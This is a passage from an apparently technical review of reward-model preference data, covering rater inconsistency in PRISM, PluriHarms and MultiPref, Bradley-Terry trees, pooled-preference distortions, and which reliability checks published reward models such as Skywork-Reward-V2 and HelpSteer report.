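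Rater weighting penalises unusual taste because q cannot fall below zero. The two teachers who preferred the well-researched essay 90% of the time would get a q near zero and almost no influence, like someone who guesses. Aczel and colleagues found that some raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. They reduce these raters' influence and treat this as removing noise. With enough comparisons, a developer could check whether such a rater is guessing or consistently preferring something else.

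*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a clinician-annotated dataset on mental healthcare. It adds parameters for each annotator to a Bradley-Terry model and combines information across questions to smooth the labels while preserving important differences between annotators.

Model judges can also have systematic faults. *Who can we trust?* (2026) studies how to combine comparisons from a jury of language models, using the probability each model assigns to an answer instead of a yes-or-no choice. It warns against fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the raw probabilities without correcting for position bias. A judge with a strong position bias would fit the scaling model poorly, but the correction could make its judgments useful.

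#### Choosing which pairs to label

Adaptive pairing can also be used when language models make the comparisons. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, the documentation for the software package pairwiseLLM, describes a scheme with "Pollitt-style rounds". The scheme includes comparisons with a changing set of reference items, which should help keep distant parts of the scale connected.

Ordinary reward data are less exposed to the inflation that Bramley and Wheadon found, because most answers appear in only one comparison and can't build up a high score through a series of lucky pairings. But a developer who looks for pairs that the reward model gets wrong faces a related problem. Suppose the model identifies the better answer in 90% of pairs, and raters record the wrong choice in 10%, independently of the model's errors. When the model and the rater disagree, the rater is wrong half the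 time. A developer who collects such pairs for further training should first have other raters judge them.

Selecting pairs in which each item has about a 50% predicted chance of winning makes careless raters harder to find, because choosing at random produces almost no misfit on such pairs.

Aczel and colleagues urge caution about their results on two image datasets for which researchers had selected the pairs adaptively, but they don't estimate how much this may have distorted the results. A developer could measure the distortion for a reward model by adapting Bramley and Wheadon's simulation. The developer would replace the raters' choices with coin flips, run the usual cycle of selecting pairs and retraining, and calculate the same accuracy and reliability figures as for the real data. Any apparent success on the coin flips would come from the selection procedure.

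## PRISM, PluriHarms and MultiPref: separating disagreement between raters from instability within one

The misfit statistic compares a rater's choices with those of other raters, so it can't show whether the rater would make the same choices again. Without knowing that, a developer can't tell whether a 60–40 split between answers A and B, like the 70% preference described earlier, comes from two groups with firm views or from raters who all waver. The developer might train a separate reward model for each group with firm views, but if all the raters waver, there are no such groups.

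### What a 60–40 split can hide

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't separate these possibilities, however many votes the developer collects. They add another possibility, that some raters see no difference between the answers and guess because the form doesn't let them choose a tie. Each of the four groups of raters below produces a 60–40 split.

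| Raters | Two different raters disagree | One rater reverses on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% see no difference and guess | 48% | 40% |
| 62.5% prefer A, 37.5% prefer B, and everyone errs 10% of the time | 48% | 18% |

Only the repeats differ. To see what they measure, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m be one rater's average over many repeats. That rater's answers on two occasions differ with probability (1 − m²)/2. For two raters drawn at random, the probability is (1 − M²)/2, where M is the average of m over all raters. Averaging the reversal rate over raters and subtracting gives

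disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = ½ × variance of m

If all raters have the same tendencies, the variance is zero and the two rates match. In the table's last row, m is +0.8 for one group and −0.8 for the other, which gives a variance of 0.6 and a gap of 30 percentage points.

Repeats alone don't reveal hidden ties. If every rater sees no difference 80% of the time and prefers A otherwise, the results look exactly like those in the top row. Letting raters declare a tie solves that problem but doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement is lasting. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties apart only by combining repeats with a tie option. They tested the method only on artificial data, and it assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

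A developer who wants only the average gap needs only a few judgments per pair. For example, one rater could judge each of 1,000 pairs twice, and another could judge each pair once. If the raters behaved like those in the last row, the developer could estimate the 30-point gap from these 3,000 judgments with a standard error of about two points.

### The same person, the same answer, a different score

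Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions hardly correlated with the answers they gave to the same questions months later. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data behind reward models may contain many non-attitudes, especially on questions about values.

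Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency within individual raters in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers in conversations on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed as a retest, so the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

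Both counts include differences that a perfectly stable rater could produce. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers, and one may have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and that a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gave a rate of 54.9%. They say little about why this pool is so much larger than 683. Its rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, so differing answers probably account for many of the differences in score.

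The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers' later analysis counts as consistent.

The choice of threshold also matters. It was set at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the score differences. In a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, 37.3% differed by at least 15 points, but only 14.7% differed by more than two of the rater's own standard deviations.

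#### The 44 exact repeats

The strongest evidence comes from 44 PRISM pairs in which one person twice scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by the likely reason for the difference.

| Classification | Pairs | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference) | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
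| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that people who lead insurrections aren't good people: 63 and 85 |

These pairs show that some ratings are very unstable, but not how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only repeats that differed by at least 15 points and don't report how many exact repeats agreed. The pairs also overlap, because the three scores for the greeting account for three of the 44 pairs.

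The classification depends on whether the researchers think anyone could have a real preference about the content. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but their definition nearly guarantees that result. A rater might also have had a reason to score the greeting differently, such as what came earlier in the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores.

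A rater's scores can change without changing which answer the rater prefers. Suppose a rater gives two answers 87 and 70 on Monday, and 54 and 37 on Friday. Both scores fall by 33 points, yet the rater would choose the same answer on both days. But if two answers have nearly equal scores, a five-point shift in one score could reverse the choice. So neither the 19.9% nor the 35.7% can be used as the reversal rate for paired choices.

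### The same request in different words

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues consider three of its seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings on these prompts, 70.8% differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

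The average scores suggest that the three pairs differ. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group found one wording more harmful. The phrase "ignoring alarms" may have influenced them unduly, or they may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app had almost equal averages (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Since these differences nearly cancelled out, they look more like instability or personal readings of the prompts. The third pair, about executives at Goldman Sachs, averaged 6.2 for both wordings. Only 5% of raters gave the two wordings very different scores, though harmless questions leave less room for large differences.

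For the four pairs that differ in substance, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters scored the worse prompt higher. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the rater scored it more than 15 points lower. They treat these reversals as likely non-attitudes, but a single researcher decided which prompt was worse, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, a question about household items used for self-injury counts as less harmful if the user says they want to avoid the risks. A rater who suspects this is a pretext could consistently disagree.

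### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't come from repeats or rewordings. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

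A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. A strict rater might give 90 to every prompt about cruelty to animals, while a lenient one gives 90 only to the most graphic. The strict rater's ratio for that theme would be zero and the lenient rater's would be high, even if both would give every prompt the same score again.

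This could also explain their finding that raters with below-average ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's ratio and average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that instability is biased towards permissive judgments, but lenient raters may simply draw more distinctions within a theme. Only a retest could show which explanation is right.

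To measure the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. They give these counts without a total, so it is unclear how they relate to the 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, and the number of those flips would be the right baseline.

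Their own statistical model suggests that removing raters is a crude remedy in any case, because a rater who is erratic on one theme may be steady on another. Differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and lasting differences between raters for only about a ninth. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits predict almost none of it.

### Objections to the non-attitude argument

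One objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a better noise model could absorb the inconsistencies, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. They reply that a single error rate mixes up responses that need different treatment. A developer can discard a meaningless score for a greeting, but a preference that depends on wording still contains information about what the rater values. They also argue that standard noise models can't easily handle errors that lean towards permissive judgments. That argument is weaker for paired choices, because a generally lenient rater raises the scores of both answers and the leniency cancels out.

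Another objection is that errors average out over enough judgments. The reply, which is correct in principle, is that averaging removes random error but leaves any error that most raters share, such as a reaction to alarming words.

Inattention could also explain a good part of the inconsistency. A distracted rater could easily have produced the three scores for the greeting. But inattention is unlikely to explain everything, because Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content.

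Cost is the easiest objection to answer. In their example, five raters make a total of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, for $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That many repeats can expose a rater who answers at random, but it is too few to rank ordinary raters, because with 20 repeats and a true reversal rate of 30%, the standard error is about ten percentage points. Pooling all the raters' repeats gives a far more precise estimate of the average reversal rate.

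They concede that they don't know how common these problems are across preference data, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

### A small retest of paired choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a more direct test. Its participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories. The chatbot had used stored facts about the participant to write only one of the answers. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%).

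Participants could answer "about the same", so the other 24 cases may include people who moved to a tie as well as people who switched sides. The tie option also means that guessing would produce less than 50% agreement. About 18% of judgments in the main study were ties. Someone who declared ties at that rate the second time and otherwise guessed would pick the original side about 41% of the time, and the participants did clearly better than that.

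If all 24 changes were reversals, and nobody's real preference had changed, Birnbaum's formula 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 would give an error rate of 20%. Even a model that correctly predicted every participant's real preference would then match only 80% of single choices. Ties or real changes of mind would make the error rate lower.

People picked the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cites this difference as a reason to train and test its reward model only on the stronger preferences. The idea is plausible, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the 75 choices came from ten people.

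Each participant judged answers to personal questions, so nobody else judged the same pairs. The retest therefore measures instability within raters, but there is no matching figure for disagreement between them.

### Splitting raters by age, sex or viewing habits

If the developer has recorded some facts about the raters, a Bradley-Terry tree can find groups with different preferences. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, describe the procedure:

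1. Fit one set of scores to all the raters.
2. Test whether those scores shift with each recorded trait, such as age.
3. If any shift is significant, split the raters on the trait with the strongest evidence, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each group until no significant shift remains or the group is too small.

In the second step, the software compares how often each rater chose an item with how often the common scores predict they would. If a rater picks an item in four of its five pairs and the scores predict 2.3, the deviation is +1.7. The software then orders the raters from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of their deviations. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero. If younger raters like the item more than older ones do, the total rises and then falls. The software tests whether this swing is larger than chance would produce,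 correcting for the number of traits tried. Because the test combines each rater's choices before comparing raters, it allows for the correlation that Bock identified in panels.

Strobl and colleagues demonstrate the method with photographs of the six finalists in the 2007 season of *Germany's Next Topmodel*. In all 15 pairs, 192 people aged 15 to 77, half of them women, judged which finalist was more attractive. Age gave the strongest evidence of a shift (p = 0.0008), and the best split was at 52. The younger group then split by whether people had watched the season regularly, and those who hadn't split by sex. The table shows each finalist's strength, scaled to add up to 1 in each group.

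| Group | Raters | Barbara | Anni | Hana | Fiona | Mandy | Anja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 52, regular viewers | 35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Up to 52, other men | 71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Up to 52, other women | 56 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Over 52 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Among the younger regular viewers, the fitted chance of choosing Anni over Anja is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.05), or 77%. Among people over 52, it is 22%. Carelessness can't explain this reversal. If one group guessed more often, its rates would move towards 50% but not cross it. But when a tree splits raters into groups with the same ranking and different gaps between scores, the groups may differ only in how carefully they judged.

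Results for small groups also need caution. Strobl and colleagues applied the method to the Vienna students who compared universities for a term abroad. One group, students who spoke Italian and Spanish well, strongly preferred Barcelona, but it contained only eight of the 303 students.

A tree can only split on recorded traits. When no traits were recorded, Strobl and colleagues suggest latent class models, which infer groups from the raters' choices. These models need several choices from each rater.

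The method would need adapting for ordinary reward data, in which each answer appears in only one pair. A developer could pool thousands of unrelated prompts by predicting choices from a few measured features, such as the difference in length, instead of fitting a score for each answer. The developer could then test whether the features' weights shift with the raters' age, profession or native language.

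### Four opinions on every pair

MultiPref has four judgments per pair, so we can measure disagreement between raters directly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this disagreement in MultiPref and in the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

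To find the causes, three of the researchers labelled 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, affecting 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Other common causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the answers contributed to the divergence in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

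Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes by raters. The labels don't fully support this, because they describe how the answers differ, not how firmly the raters held their views. Someone may prefer the long answer on Monday and the short one on Friday. If all four raters shared the same preference and each picked against it 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would still contain a dissenting vote. This calculation ignores ties and slight preferences, but it shows that a disagreement rate of 39% is not by itself evidence of lasting differences between raters. The strongly opposed judgments are better evidence, though Zhang and colleagues report no repeated judgments that would confirm that the differences last.

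#### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model should give two answers similar scores when raters are divided over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with the majority's choice for each pair and once with every rater's choice. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the models' score gaps between answers were about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

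They then tested whether a small gap between scores could identify the pairs with strongly opposed preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
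| Bradley-Terry, majority's choice | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every choice | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Majority labels cause trouble because they give a 3–1 split the same label as a 4–0 split. Training on every rater's choice preserves the difference, and a well-calibrated model would learn a smaller gap between the two responses' scores when the split is 3–1. But the network has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, and the Bradley-Terry models apparently didn't learn to.

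The model in the last row gives each answer a mean and a variance instead of a single score, and combines them as in Thurstone's full law. During training, Zhang and colleagues set the correlation between the two answers according to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. The model detects contested pairs better than chance and predicts choices as accurately as the others. Its variance doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another or with themselves, because no rater judged the same pair twice in the training data.

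Model judges have a similar problem. One that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in pairs on which raters agreed (73.1%). A language model that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request may therefore lose to one that guesses what the user meant, even when people disagree about which response is better.

### What one score does to two groups

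Pooling raters with different tastes can create cycles, but it can also distort scores even when the pooled choices form a consistent order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater, each following its own Bradley-Terry model.

| Answer | Score for type 1 | Score for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
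| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If raters compare only A and B, they split almost evenly, with 50.2% choosing B. C isn't anyone's favourite, but adding it changes the order. A beats C 86% of the time, because both types of rater prefer A to C. B beats C only 63% of the time, because type 1 usually prefers C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A first and predicts that 58% of raters will choose it over B. A developer could therefore change which answer the reward model scores higher by adding weak alternatives to the data.

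In another example, 90% of raters slightly prefer B to A (by 0.5), while 10% find B offensive and prefer A by 10.5. B wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted score, even though A's average across raters is higher. A paired choice records only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. Repeated answers could show that the 10% never choose B, but deciding how much their objection should count would still be an ethical judgment, not a statistical one.

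### Finding the types

A developer could avoid these distortions by recovering the two types from the choices, but one anonymous comparison per rater isn't enough to do that. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so even millions of single comparisons wouldn't distinguish them.

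*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that identifying rater types takes rankings of at least three answers, and this problem is the reason. In the example, rankings separate the two populations because one produces only two orders and the other produces all six. Two comparisons from each rater would also work, provided we know which rater made them. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the population with two camps, but only a third of those who prefer A to B do so in the other population.

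Rankings don't remove the need for repeated judgments, because all six orders would also be equally common if every rater ranked the answers at random. Only asking the same people again would distinguish a population divided among six stable preferences from one with no stable preferences. The same limit applied to Chawla and colleagues' mixtures within a single language model.

### Consistent raters who mean different things by "helpful"

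Even a lasting difference between raters may not be a difference in values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would make their disagreement look like a firm difference in preference. Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way for different groups, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect a failure of invariance. Separate reward models may be appropriate for raters who differ in values, but if raters understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question.

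Test designers look for such failures by checking for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is unusually hard for one group compared with people of similar overall ability in another. *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models*, a page about the software for Bradley-Terry trees, lists a version of the method that checks for this in exams. A similar analysis of preference data might show that two groups of raters agree on factual questions but disagree on requests for personal advice. The developer would then know where to look, but not whether the groups read the instructions differently or want different things from a chatbot.

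Interviews with a few raters could suggest whether two groups interpret "helpful" differently or prefer different answers, and an experiment could test this. Raters would judge the same pairs under three questions: which answer is more helpful, which is more informative, and which they would rather receive themselves. If the groups disagree only about "helpful", they probably interpret the word differently. If they agree about which answer is more informative but still want different answers for themselves, clearer instructions might make their labels match without changing what either group prefers.

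## Published reward models: which checks their developers report

Developers who publish a reward model nearly always report its accuracy at picking the better answer, but they vary in what else they report. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models from Skywork AI and includes long appendices about the data. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) describes a reward-model benchmark that uses votes from Chatbot Arena.

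The last column of the table gives examples from other work. Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2-Preference, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor more than four times as large. *WildReward* (2026) presents a reward model trained on users' conversations with chatbots. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained to judge answers to legal questions.

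| Check | Liu and colleagues | Frick and colleagues | Examples from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 85.8% on average over seven benchmarks (main 8B model) | 57% to 69% on votes about hard prompts | Franzone and colleagues: with confidence intervals |
| Agreement between raters | 81% on objective pairs, 76% on subjective pairs | Not reported | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2: kappa of 0.489 before filtering |
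| Calibration | Not reported | Brier scores, but not for single votes | *WildReward*: error under 3% after rescaling |
| Same rater judging a pair twice | Not reported | Not reported | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: 75 pairs |
| Rater identities | Fewer than 20 annotators, no results by rater | 6,120 voters, no results by voter | MultiPref: 227 raters |
| Cycles | Discussed but not counted | Not reported | Huang and colleagues: accuracy of a model that allows cycles |
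| Dimensionality | Not reported | Not reported | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2: one rating against five |
| Order effects | Random order for model judges, effect not reported | Not reported | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2: slight lean to the second answer |
| Fit by rater group | Not reported | Not reported | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3: preference strength by vendor, not fit |

"Not reported" means that the document gives no such result. Either team may have run the check without publishing it.

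### Agreement after filtering

HelpSteer annotators chose among six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raw HelpSteer2 judgments had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropping pairs where those three spanned more than two points, raised it to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 after similar filtering, though they kept the pairs that averaged zero.

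Filtering alone could produce figures almost this high. Five annotators who choose among the six options at random always produce at least three judgments on the same side, as in the earlier coin-flip example, so the rule never drops a pair. Kappa among the three most similar judgments would still exceed 0.8, the level that Wang and colleagues take to indicate strong reliability. Some HelpSteer pairs had only three annotators, and if those three chose at random, the rule would drop 72% of such pairs. The raw figure of 0.489, rather than the filtered figures, shows clearly that the real annotators weren't choosing at random.

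Averages can also hide order effects. HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. HelpSteer3's average judgment is close to zero, at −0.003, but its coding pairs averaged −0.128, a lean towards the first answer that is more than six standard errors from zero, and its other pairs leaned slightly the other way. Annotators may have favoured the first answer in the coding pairs because of its position, or stronger language models may have supplied it more often.

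In HelpSteer3, annotators from two companies also differed in how firmly they judged. Those from Scale AI judged the general, science and coding pairs and mostly gave firm judgments. Those from Translated judged the multilingual pairs and more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Having both companies judge the same few hundred pairs would separate the two explanations.

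### How Skywork-Reward-V2 handles inconsistent labels

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or answers for over 99% of the data. The first stage of curation worked on about a million pairs, in eight rounds:

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it.
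2. Trained annotators checked some of the pairs, using search engines and language models for help. Their verdicts became the "gold" labels. They discarded pairs for which they couldn't tell which answer was better.
3. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar gold-labelled pairs as examples.
4. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair that the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the next round. Pairs that the model got right with low confidence also led to new retrievals, but fewer.

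In the second stage, software checked the labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. It kept a pair only if the label agreed with a "gold" reward model, which the team had trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of model judges. This left 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the team also reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained on those pairs, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

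Liu and colleagues say they designed this process to find "inconsistent preference regions", including cycles and near ties, before these dominate training. But they don't count the cycles before or after the process. They also use "cycle" loosely, for conflicting labels across similar prompts. Raters can prefer A to B on one prompt, the equivalent of B to C on another, and the equivalent of C to A on a third without being inconsistent, because the prompts differ.

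#### Testing the model or changing the data

The filtered labels would contain no cycles even if raters' preferences did. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so labels that all agree with one reward model can't form a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and the gold reward model scores A highest and C lowest. The filter keeps the labels "A over B" and "B over C" and drops or reverses "C over A". The resulting labels are transitive, although two-thirds of raters prefer C to A. To test transitivity, the developer would have to count cycles before filtering.

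Filtering also widens the gaps between scores, as removing the two dissenting teachers did for the essays. If the filter removes or reverses every vote for the less popular answer, it erases any minority preference along with the mistakes, and training keeps widening the gap.

Many of the labels removed from the Skywork data were probably mistakes. Human annotators checked random samples and agreed with the label on 86% of the pairs the filter had kept, and with the reversal on 92% of the pairs it had reversed. When the team filtered with an older Skywork reward model instead, these figures were 69% and 57%. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the annotators checked.

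It is harder to tell how far the gold labels represent people's own preferences. Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and measured how often the new label matched the old one:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |
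| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

The full method matched the gold labels more often than unaided people did. Better fact-checking could explain this on objective pairs. On subjective pairs, which often have no fact to check, the advantage may come partly from shared guidelines, because the gold annotators also followed criteria that language models had drafted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. They also mention an early experiment in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format.

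The legal dataset rules out cycles at an earlier step. Franzone and colleagues had four language models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with six different sets of retrieved passages for each question. A model judge labelled each answer for whether it attempted the question, stayed faithful to the passages, was correct and was complete. When the passages contained the evidence, a fixed rule compared two answers on these points in order and preferred the one that did better on the first point where they differed. When the passages didn't contain the evidence, the rule preferred an answer that declined to respond. Each answer's labels stay the same in every comparison, so the preferences must be transitive. Tversky's employer chose in a cycle by ignoring small differences, but this rule counts every difference. Labels from other model judges preserved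 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%, which is reassuring about the labels but doesn't test whether lawyers would rank the four points in that order.

### What accuracy can show

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every pair. A perfect model always scores that answer higher, yet it matches only 70% of single votes. The same model looks better if the benchmark combines several votes:

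| What the benchmark counts as correct | Perfect model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 70% |
| The majority of three raters | 78% |
| The majority of five raters | 84% |
| The unanimous choice of three raters, with split pairs dropped | 93% |

An accuracy of 75% could therefore be excellent on one benchmark and mediocre on another. Developers sometimes report how often two raters agree, but this gives only a range for the highest accuracy a model could reach. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, a perfect model would match 83.6% of their individual choices. If they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would match only 72.6%. Collecting repeated judgments of each pair would narrow this range.

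A reward model's accuracy can show that the limit on accuracy is at least that high. The experimental Skywork model matched 79.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Unless votes from the benchmark leaked into training, Arena voters must therefore side with the majority at least about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues searched for overlaps with the benchmark and found none after their initial cleaning.

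A single accuracy figure also averages over very different kinds of prompt. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model and a public one with human choices, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

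The lower figures for coding could mean that the reward models are worse at judging code or that people disagree more about it. Without repeated judgments, we can't tell which.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using answers that are known to be right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model scores one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Human disagreement doesn't limit the score, so a perfect model should get close to 100%. But Wang and colleagues point out that in the original RewardBench, the correct mathematics answers used a different format from the incorrect ones, so a reward model could pick the right answer by its format.

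Confidence intervals are useful in smaller studies, but the usual formulas assume that pairs are independent and can make the intervals too narrow when they are not. Franzone and colleagues test on 156 legal pairs, so at an accuracy of 75% the usual interval extends about seven points in each direction. But the whole dataset has 1,220 pairs from 100 questions, about twelve per question, and a reward model that handles one question badly may get several of that question's pairs wrong.

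### Calibration as a partial test of fit

Developers can't use ordinary reward data to test whether one score per answer fits, so the nearest substitute is to check calibration. They usually summarise it as the expected calibration error. They group pairs by predicted probability, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration on RewardBench. A general language model was 69.6% accurate with a calibration error of 26.7%, and the best reward model trained from it was 90.9% accurate with a calibration error of 5.2%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) also finds that well-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 tend to be accurate. But the link is imperfect and varies between categories, so accuracy isn't a reliable measure of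 calibration.

The size of the test matters when comparing these errors. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average error of about 3% by chance.

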